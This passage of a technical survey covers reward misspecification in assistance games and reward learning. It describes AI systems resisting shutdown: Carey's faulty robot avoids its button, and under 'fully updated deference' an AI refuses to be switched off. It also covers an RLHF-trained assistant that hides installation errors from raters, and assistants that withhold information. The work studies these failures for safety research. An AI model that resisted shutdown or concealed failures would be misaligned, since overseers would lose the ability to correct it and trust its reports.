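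None of this contradicts the theorem that waiting for a rational human never looks worse than the alternatives, because the theorem is about value as the robot estimates it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* assumes that both players know the distribution from which Nature draws the action's value, but a robot with a missing hypothesis has the wrong distribution. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only boundedly rational, a robot that is certain of her preferences will disable its off switch, and deleting a hypothesis can make the robot certain.

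### Carey's counterexamples

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies a longer game in which the error is a programming mistake. At each step the human recommends an action, and the robot hears it and then does what it thinks best. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. With probability 0.9 the robot has the correct formula. With probability 0.1 it has a sign error and believes, without suspecting a mistake, that the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$.

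The faulty robot has the right list of parameters and the right odds. But it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, when it is really worth either 2 or −50. The −50 is missing from its reward space, just as the −20 was before. Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, the robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games this costs her 50, and even if everything else goes perfectly her average is

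$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05.$$

Carey then adds a shutdown button that leads to an off state worth 0. He judges each version of the robot by Soares and colleagues' four conditions for corrigibility, or openness to correction. The robot should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press or to press the button itself. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands.

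| Design | What the faulty robot does | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Carries on, because it expects at least 2 from doing so | Shut down when told |
| A hard-coded rule makes it obey | Shuts down | None |
| Same rule, but the robot can avoid the button | Avoids it | No incentive to prevent the press |
| Same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot with the correct formula | No incentive to press its own button |
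| Same, with shutdown worth whatever the robot expected from carrying on | Avoids the button if this brings even a slight benefit | No incentive to prevent the press |

The hard-coded rule works as long as the robot can't get around it. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This earns her 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The last design is a simple version of utility indifference, Armstrong's proposal to compensate an agent for being switched off. It succeeds if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off. But if the robot can use the button's parts for something else, which it might be able to do, it prefers to avoid the button. Avoiding the button can also represent building a second agent that has no button, which violates the condition about other agents.

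Carey chose the probabilities and the size of the loss, so the examples prove that these designs can fail but don't show how often they would. Earlier theorems guarantee that a robot does at least as well by following its own judgement as by obeying orders, but they assume that its posterior is correct, and the faulty robot's posterior never will be. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button precisely when other precautions have failed, so the button shouldn't depend on an error-free prior and reward function. He would prefer a small module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it and some small incentive to keep it. He thinks the CIRL framework could describe such a robot, but he doesn't construct one.

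### Missing features and superfluous ones

Designers often give a robot a fixed list of features and let it learn their weights, as in the navigation experiment. If the person cares about a feature that the designers left out, the true reward is not among those the robot considers. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates this case. In each round, a human gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The paper measures the robot's obedience (the probability that it follows an order) and its autonomy advantage (the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys).

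With a correct model, the optimal robot's advantage is never negative. If the human sometimes gives bad orders, the robot learns what she wants from the orders as a whole and overrules the bad ones. Milli and colleagues ran simulations to test the effect of wrong features, using ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the human. They drew the weights and each action's features at random and had the robot use the weights that best explained her orders so far. When they gave the robot irrelevant extra features, it was more obedient than with the correct model, and its advantage still eventually rose to the maximum. When they removed features, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative.

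For example, suppose the only feature in a car's reward is speed, and the car can go slowly, at a moderate pace or fast, with values of −1, 0 and 1. If the weight on speed is positive, fast is best, and if it is negative, slow is best. No weight makes the moderate pace better than both. If a passenger orders the moderate pace because she is late for work but feels sick when the car goes fast, the car will never treat her order as correct. With a second feature for comfort, some weights would make the moderate pace best, and the car could follow her order.

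Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether the weights that best explain that order alone would have led it to take the same action. With the right features, the action should nearly always match the order. If there are mismatches too often, the robot obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

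The test assumes that the robot perceives the orders correctly. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When the human repeatedly orders the good action, the robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad action for as long as it runs, so if the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

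### Fully updated deference

A robot that is still learning what people want has a reason to listen to them, but it may lose that reason as it learns more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. The AI then gives up the blue theory and considers the other two equally likely.

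Suppose an AI values complete success at 1 and has two equally likely theories left about which product people want. If it picks one theory, it expects 0.5, and if it makes half of each product, it gets 0.5 for certain. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want. They may be less capable than the AI, but if it values their efforts at 0.7, it will prefer being switched off to either alternative. With more theories left, guessing is worth less, so the AI will defer even if people are less capable than that. This is the argument for expecting an assistance-game robot to accept shutdown.

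But the AI can also refuse the shutdown, find out which theory is true, and act on it. This is worth almost 1. If one of the theories is true, people get what they want. If they want neither paperclips nor staples, the AI ends up certain of a false theory, and people can't correct it because their objections no longer change its beliefs.

The essay *updated deference* argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI has a reason to resist being switched off even before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will learn more later. Making it harder for the AI to learn from people doesn't solve this. The AI has a reason to defer to people only if it believes that what they do depends on the true reward, but then it can also learn the reward by watching them. If some uncertainty is impossible to resolve, the AI will average over it and behave as though it had a fixed goal. It also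 has a reason to resist changes to its prior, because a new prior would lead it to a different goal.

The essay suggests that solving the problem would require the AI to believe that its reasoning about its goal is flawed in a way that more evidence won't fix. It compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that whichever of two cities he chooses will turn out to be the wrong one. The essay doesn't claim that the problem is unsolvable, but it doesn't turn the analogy into a working design.

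### Would a broader prior help?

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and co-wrote the CIRL and off-switch papers, replied in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. He maintains that a robot that starts from a weak prior over rewards and converges gradually would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original papers. Simulations by Milli and colleagues, Russell among them, support a similar policy, since superfluous features did no lasting harm and missing ones did.

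The reply depends on the prior giving the true reward some probability. The off-switch example illustrates how much this helps. Suppose the action is worth −20, but the robot thinks there is only one chance in a thousand of that and that otherwise the action is worth +10. The human objects each time the robot proposes the action, and the robot assumes that she is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Each objection is then nine times as likely if the action is harmful, so the odds that it is harmful rise from 1:999 to 9:999, then to 81:999 and 729:999. The robot does better to stop once it gives the harmful case a probability above one third, so it overrules her twice and gives in at the third objection, when the probability reaches 42%.

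If the robot gives the true reward a starting probability of one in a million, it overrules her five times before it defers, but if that probability is zero, it overrules her forever. A very small starting probability therefore leads to only a few more mistakes than a moderate one. This works only if the robot hears her objections and the early mistakes aren't fatal, because objections after a fatal mistake come too late.

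Carey doubts that anyone can build such a prior. Reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will rely on approximations, and these have to work in every future situation where the robot's values might diverge from people's. A prior over rewards also needs a correct account of how people's behaviour depends on their rewards. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann found that nothing can be learned about a person's reward without assumptions about how that person is irrational.

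In the exchange, Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. Russell compares the rule to an algorithm for square roots, which works much better than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. The comparison is weak in one respect, because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but nobody has a comparable check for a person's values. Yudkowsky also objects that a perfect rule would produce an AI that people never need to switch off, while an imperfect one would produce an AI that they need to switch off and can't. The broad prior answers the first half of this dilemma well, but it helps with the second half only if the AI itself considers the rule's imperfections possible.

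### Is there a true reward to include?

CIRL assumes that the person has a reward and that it stays the same. Astral Codex Ten objects that people don't really have utility functions, which are a useful fiction in some economic models. A person's goals change from one day to the next, and their considered wishes conflict with what they do. They may want something but not its consequences, and whether they favour or oppose a plan may depend on how it is described.

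If this is right, adding more rewards to the list can't make it well-specified. Suppose someone asks her robot in the evening to wake her at six, and at six tells it to let her sleep. Whether she has a fixed preference for getting up at six or for sleeping in, one of the requests is a mistake. A reward that depends on the time of day can make sense of both, but it then treats the evening's request as no longer relevant in the morning, which defeats the purpose of asking. Whether the robot should wake her depends on which wish should count, and her behaviour doesn't settle that.

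A designer could choose a rule for resolving such conflicts and define the reward as whatever the rule produces. The reward would then exist, and a theorem about it could hold, but the theorem's usefulness would depend on how good the rule is. The objection is strongest against the idea that a robot could discover the right rule by watching people. It is weaker for narrow tasks like carrying a cup, where people's preferences are stable enough for a robot to learn and the more pressing risk is that its designers forgot a feature.

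### Noticing that a feature is missing

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup near a person. She pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it detects that the push also moved the cup closer to the table. An ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup lower.

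The strange way she chose to lower a cup is a clue that the robot's hypotheses are incomplete. Bobu and colleagues use the exponential choice rule from the rug example, where $\beta$ measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but theirs has the robot estimate it along with $\theta$, the weights on the features. If her behaviour makes sense under some $\theta$, the estimate of $\beta$ is high. If it looks irrational under every $\theta$, the estimate is low for all of them, which suggests that the robot is missing whatever she cares about.

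For physical corrections, the robot needs an answer while it is still moving, so it uses a shortcut. It compares her push $u$ with the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features in the same way, and estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which she can push. Suppose $k = 7$ and her push has a squared strength of 25. If the gentlest equivalent push has a squared strength of 24, then $\hat\beta = 3.5$ and the correction was efficient. If it is 1, then $\hat\beta$ is about 0.15, and she was probably trying to do something else. The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the correction concerned a feature it knows, and learns less from the correction when this probability is low.

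Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm, in two tasks where the relevant feature was among those the robot considered and two where it wasn't. When the feature was missing, the robot had significantly lower regret than one that learned from every correction ($p = 0.001$), but there was no significant difference when the feature was included. Participants also reported less unintended learning, though they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The experimenters told them which behaviour to teach, so the study didn't test the method on people's own preferences.

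*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to demonstrations and finds a case where it fails. The robot's hypotheses covered efficiency and distance from the table and from a laptop, but not distance from people. When twelve participants showed it how to keep a cup away from their bodies, it correctly had low confidence in every hypothesis. But when they started from a different position, some of their demonstrations also happened to avoid the laptop, and from such a demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. Its confidence fell when it considered all twelve demonstrations together, because the others did not avoid the laptop.

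Bobu and colleagues expect this confusion to become more common as hypothesis spaces grow, because a more expressive space is more likely to contain a false explanation for what a person does. This complicates the case for a broad prior. Adding features makes a robot more obedient, but if the true feature is still missing, it also makes that harder to detect.

Milli and colleagues' robot obeys when it detects the problem. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone could stop and ask, while one that receives occasional corrections could ignore those it doesn't understand. Ignoring them is sensible when someone bumps the robot's arm, but it would be a bad way to treat a shutdown command, which is most important when the robot can't see the reason for it.

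### Limiting the number of surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) bounds how often a robot can make a mistake. The robot faces a series of tasks, each with a reward $R$ that it knows. A person also has general concerns $\theta_\star$, such as courtesy to other drivers, which apply to every task but which the robot doesn't know. In each task, the robot proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best one.

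The robot has no probabilities over rewards. It starts with a region that contains every possible $\theta_\star$, with each of its $d$ components between −1 and 1, and encloses the region in an ellipsoid. It then acts as if the centre $c$ were the truth. Let $x$ describe how much the robot's policy would produce of each thing the person might care about, and let $x^\star$ describe the same for her demonstration. By the robot's estimate its own policy was at least as good, but by her reward the demonstration was better by more than $\epsilon$. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

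$$(\theta_\star - c)^\top (x^\star - x) > \epsilon.$$

So the truth lies on one side of a plane through the centre, and the robot can discard everything on the other side. It encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. The cuts never remove rewards very close to the true one, so the volume can't shrink forever. The number of surprises is therefore at most

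$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}.$$

With ten features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 1,065. It holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the number of surprises for any algorithm is at least proportional to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. If the robot can choose its own tasks, it needs only about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations, because it can run a binary search on every component at once.

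This approach doesn't need a prior, but it still needs a well-specified reward space. The true $\theta_\star$ has to lie in the starting region and stay the same. The robot has to know how its actions affect the world in each task, and the person has to recognize every serious shortfall and demonstrate an optimal policy. In the basic version, the reward can be any bounded function of the state, so the reward space is complete as long as the list of states is complete. With many states, the bound is too weak to be useful, so designers would describe states by a few features instead and would again have to choose the right ones.

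If the robot's features leave out something the person cares about, two tasks can look identical to the robot while the person wants different things in them. A driver might want a gentle route when her baby is asleep in the car and a fast one otherwise. A robot with no feature for the baby can keep surprising her indefinitely, because no set of weights fits both her gentle and her fast demonstrations.

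The bound also limits the number of surprises but not the total damage they cause. When the person reviews a policy before the robot carries it out, she loses only the time it takes to give a demonstration. Amin and colleagues also analyse a more realistic version in which she watches the robot act and steps in only after it has made a mistake. The theorem counts a clumsy parking manoeuvre and a fatal collision as one surprise each, even though a thousand clumsy manoeuvres might be tolerable and a single fatal collision would not be.

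## What happens when the agent misreads how people behave or what they can see?

As the rug example showed, an agent that has the true reward on its list can still settle on a false one if it is wrong about the owner's reliability $\beta$. The robot can't learn both $\beta$ and the reward from her choices, however long it watches her. The exponential choice rule depends only on the product of the two, so flipping the sign of both leaves every probability the same.

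### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward and $p$ is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. They assume that the agent already knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly, so watching her longer would teach it nothing. It only has to split $\pi$ into a planner and a reward. At least three splits always work:

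- She is rational. Her reward is 1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward is the negative of that one, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- She has no preferences. Her reward is 0 everywhere, and her planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

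Someone who takes an umbrella when it rains may want to stay dry and be good at it, may want to get wet and be bad at it, or may want nothing at all. Every reward fits her behaviour under some planner. If an agent can't exclude any reward, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have. Similarly, the agent in the two-button trap lost at least half of the attainable reward under one of its hypotheses.

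Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair $(p, R)$. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$. Each of the three splits above adds only a few lines of code to $\pi$, so it is about as simple as possible. If $(p, R)$ is the correct pair, its anti-rational counterpart needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so preferring the simpler pair can't distinguish a person's reward from its opposite.

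They also argue that the correct pair is more complex than the three simple ones, so an agent that prefers simplicity would choose a wrong pair over the correct one. This is a conjecture, and their evidence for it is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to get such details right. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it does assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair had the shortest program.

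Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that no amount of observation can supply these "normative assumptions". People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions.

Kosoy argues that we can attribute goals to an agent based on its behaviour. Roughly, she treats a goal as more probable if it is simple and if a random policy is unlikely to achieve it at least as well as the observed policy does. The anti-rational reading does badly on this measure because almost any random policy would serve the person's supposed goal better than her own does. The reading without preferences also fails, since every policy suits an indifferent person equally well. The first reading is harder to exclude because the person achieves its reward perfectly, but that reward has to specify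 her action in every state, which makes it complicated and therefore less probable.

This reply assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, and that what they want is simpler than what they do. The first assumption is itself normative, so Kosoy's claim is compatible with the theorem. It is sensible for umbrellas, but it works less well when people consistently fail to get what they want. If someone tries to give up smoking every January and always fails, then under this assumption her behaviour suggests that she wants to smoke.

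### Which errors a human model tolerates

Since the agent has to assume something about people, it matters how wrong the assumption can be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise way to ask this. Let $f$ be the human model that the agent assumes and $g$ the true relation between reward and behaviour. Both are functions from rewards to policies. If the person's reward is $R^\star$, the agent observes the policy $g(R^\star)$, and with unlimited data it settles on a reward $R_h$ that would explain this policy if $f$ were true:

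$$f(R_h) = g(R^\star).$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^\star$, $f$ gives the right answer when it is true, and $f$ can explain any policy that $g$ produces.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. For example, a commuter might take the train 60% of the time, the bus 30% and her car 10%. An agent that applies the exponential choice rule infers that she likes the train best, then the bus, then the car. But she prefers the car to the bus and often forgets to consider it. The inferred reward meets the weaker standard because it gets her favourite right, but it fails the stronger one, so the agent will wrongly put her on the bus when the trains are on strike.

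The table gives the results for the three models of human behaviour that researchers use most. The Boltzmann-rational model applies the exponential choice rule to the long-run value of each action. The maximum causal entropy model describes someone who values randomness in her own behaviour as well as reward.

| Human model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
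|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions remain the most likely | A wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description known | A wrong weight on randomness |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless here because the agent can compensate by rescaling the rewards. A person with $\beta = 2$ and rewards of 1 behaves exactly like a person with $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 2, and doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policies are better. The scale does matter once the agent weighs the reward against something it measures separately, such as the harm of interrupting the person. The theorem covers only positive values of $\beta$, so it doesn't apply if the agent gets the sign wrong.

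None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. This is a serious restriction because estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. But the standard for robustness is strict, since any change in the optimal policies counts as a failure. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward.

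### How a tiny error can reverse the reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in the assumed model of behavior can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, a person who optimizes one reward loses little as measured by the other. The paper proves that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the standard models can't guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true reward, which is about how far apart almost all pairs of rewards are.

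For example, a person can go straight home, which is worth 0, or take a detour with a reward of $r_1$ on the first step and $r_2$ on the second. The detour is worth $r_1 + \gamma r_2$, and her choices reveal only this total. Her discount factor is 0.90 and the total is 0.5, so she slightly prefers the detour. An agent that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 could explain this with $r_1 = -90.5$ and $r_2 = 100$, since $-90.5 + 91 = 0.5$. But with her real discount factor, these rewards make the detour worth $-90.5 + 90 = -0.5$, so the agent has learned a reward that favours going straight home. If the agent assumed 0.9001 instead, a second reward of 10,000 could cause the same reversal.

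The same thing can happen if the agent is wrong about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor, on which someone who tries to step right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward could be 1 for any rightward move. Another could be −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If both rewards give leftward moves the negatives of these values, she behaves the same way under both on the slippery floor. On a floor with good grip, she would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

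A further theorem covers any human model in which small changes to the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. If a person's policy differs slightly from what such a model predicts, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be usefully accurate. For example, a very weak preference for tea and a very weak preference for coffee both lead to nearly random choices, so a slight error in the predicted odds can make the agent infer the wrong preference. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because a reward can be large in ways that don't affect choices, such as a big bonus that the person gets whatever she does.

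All these results concern the worst case. One pair of rewards that the agent confuses is enough to break the guarantee, and the detour example needs two large rewards that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent could avoid some of the failures by considering only plausible rewards, but they note that the true reward has to be among those that remain.

### When a better model does give a better reward

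Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. In their setup, the reward has parameters $\theta$, and the agent chooses the $\tilde\theta$ that makes the demonstrations most likely. They measure reward error as the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and the true $\theta^\star$, and error in the human model as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones.

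Hong and colleagues' first theorem concerns the worst case. When actions are continuous, for any human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameter $\theta$ is more than half of the largest possible value. In their example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers high numbers if $\theta$ is high and low numbers if it is low. If she picks 0.9, the agent infers a high $\theta$. But she could have a $\theta$ near 0 and a strange attraction to a tiny interval around 0.9, which makes numbers there a billion times as likely as the model predicts. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she picks from it only about once in a thousand times, so the model describes her well otherwise. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her quirk has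 to fall exactly where the data are.

The second theorem excludes quirks of this kind. It requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in $\theta$, which means that its graph curves downward by at least some amount $c$ in every direction. Roughly, an action that becomes less popular as a reward parameter rises can't become more popular again later. If chocolate is already someone's favourite, making it taste even better shouldn't switch her to vanilla. Under this condition,

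$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^\star\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^\star \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the person's real policy under her true reward, $\tilde\pi$ is the one the model predicts, and the average on the right is over the states she visits. With $c = 0.5$ and an average divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.2. To halve that distance, researchers would have to reduce the model's divergence to a quarter.

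The condition also explains how this result fits with those of Skalse and Abate. In the detour example, many combinations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to exactly the same behaviour. The log-probability is flat along those combinations, so it isn't strongly concave and the bound doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and they treat several equally good fits as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because a very small reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

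For specific biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of the bias. If the person's discount factor is $\gamma^\star$ and the model's is $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^\star)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^\star|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. The bound shrinks in proportion to the error, but it starts very high. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it is about 11. Even a model that predicted all five actions with equal probability could never have a divergence above 1.6.

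The experiments are more encouraging than these constants, because small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward in every case. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could cross dangerous ground to reach a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer spot worth 1, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Some of these people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were too short-sighted. In the computer game Lunar Lander, the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

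Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated its behavior as the true human policy. They then changed the agent's model of the player step by step, from near-optimal play towards that policy. As the model got closer to the policy, the agent inferred the landing pad's position more accurately.

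This is good evidence that ordinary human clumsiness doesn't cause the worst case when the agent has to learn a single number, but weaker evidence about richer rewards, where large terms have more chances to cancel out. The researchers also improved the model by mixing in more and more of the correct answer, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias at a time may leave others in place.

### Options the person never considered

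*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice the cheaper packet beside it, which contains more peanuts. A robot that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

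If a person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list of possible options, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues study cases in which the robot can't detect the error this way. In four gridworlds with patches of lava, a simulated human demonstrated the best route she knew, and the robot interpreted it using a different list of routes. They measured regret relative to a robot that had the right list.

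When the best route was on both lists, the average effect was tiny. Regret was 0.04 if the robot's list left out some of the human's options and −0.04 if it included extra ones, so the second error helped very slightly. The two figures are equal and opposite because, if the human would choose the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain. The paper proves that the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

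The results were much worse when the human didn't know the best route and also had options that weren't on the robot's list. Average regret was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. In one case, the human chose the less bad of two long routes through lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that she wanted to walk a long way through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, because a longer list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. This protects against a complete reversal, but the peanut robot learned the wrong lesson from a list that was already too long. In simulations of that kind of error, regret averaged 0.23 over 24 trials with randomly generated lists, which the researchers call unrealistic. They also tested one realistic bias, in which the human considered only routes that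 ended at the goal and overlooked a lava-free route that didn't. Regret was then 0.67.

### Rewarding a failure that nobody sees

People who rate an AI system's work often don't know what happened, whereas the people in these examples do, even if they misjudge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models, people compare pairs of results. The system learns a reward that explains their comparisons and then maximizes it. If raters see everything and follow the exponential choice rule, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every course of events up to a constant, which is enough to find the optimal policy.

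Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what happens. Let $G(s)$ be the true total reward of a course of events $s$, and $O(s)$ what the rater sees of it. From this she forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and she judges the result by the average reward she expects under that belief. If the learner assumes that she saw everything, it learns

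$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

instead of $G$. The AI is then trying to make the visible part of its work look good.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. Suppose half of all installations succeed. A successful installation is worth 6 and prints a confirmation. A failed one is worth −4 if the errors are visible and −5 if the assistant hides them, because the problem is then harder to repair. Doing nothing is worth 0 and leaves the log empty. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so she values the log at $0.8 \times 0 - 0.2 \times 5 = -1$.

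| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Leaves the system alone | 0 | −1 |

Training on her ratings produces an assistant that hides its errors, even though she isn't especially naive. She values an empty log at $-5q$, where $q$ is the probability she gives to a hidden failure, so she prefers it to a visible failure worth −4 whenever $q$ is below 80%. If only a third of installations succeeded, leaving the system alone would be best, but it would be the worst of the three options by her ratings.

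Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the AI makes its results look better than they are. They contrast it with overjustification, in which the AI accepts a worse outcome to correct an unfairly bad impression, for example by filling the screen with logs to prove that it did the work. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, then a policy that is optimal for $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but not for $G$ shows at least one of these two faults. Other researchers had already seen something similar in experiments, including an early one in which raters misinterpreted the movements of a simulated robot hand.

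The problem would disappear if the rater knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly. She would then know that this assistant never leaves the system alone, so she would read an empty log as a hidden failure, worth −5, and hiding errors would no longer benefit the assistant. More realistically, the learner could take her limited view into account. Lang and colleagues analyse a learner that knows exactly what she believes after each observation. In proof-of-concept experiments, modelling her limited view could improve results.

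But even a perfect model of the rater may not be enough. In the software example, her comparisons show how much she values an empty log, which tells the learner only that

$$0.8\,u + 0.2\,h = -1,$$

where $u$ is the value of an untouched system and $h$ that of a hidden failure. The true values $u = 0$ and $h = -5$ satisfy this, but so do $u = -2$ and $h = 3$, which would make hiding a failure a good thing. More ratings of the same kind can't settle the matter. Lang and colleagues prove that the ambiguity vanishes in some settings, while in others it is large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret.

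### An assistant that controls what the person sees

Lang and colleagues leave out AIs that tell people directly how well they are doing, such as one that manages someone's savings and assures her that they are growing. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a broader definition that covers this case. Both players in a CIRL game see the state of the world, but in a partially observable assistance game each player receives private observations, whose probabilities depend on the new state and on both players' actions. The assistant can therefore affect what the person observes as well as the world itself. The person's policy depends only on her own past observations and actions. These games are computationally equivalent to general cooperative games in which the players have different information, so they bring back the difficulty that the CIRL coordinator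 avoided.

Sharing the person's reward doesn't always remove the incentive to interfere. Suppose an assistant passes on reports about two flats to someone who follows the exponential choice rule with $\beta = 1$. Flat A is worth 3 to her and flat B is worth 2. If she reads both reports, she takes A 73% of the time and gets 2.73 on average. If the assistant withholds the report on B, and she values an unknown flat at 0, she takes A 95% of the time and gets 2.95 on average, so an assistant that shares her reward and models her correctly would withhold the report.

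If the assistant has misjudged her and B is really worth 4, withholding the report lowers her average by 0.68, from 3.73 to 3.05, compared with the 0.22 she gains when the assistant is right. She would also be less likely to correct the mistake, because the withheld report was her evidence that B was the better flat.

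## What does a subjective regret bound promise?

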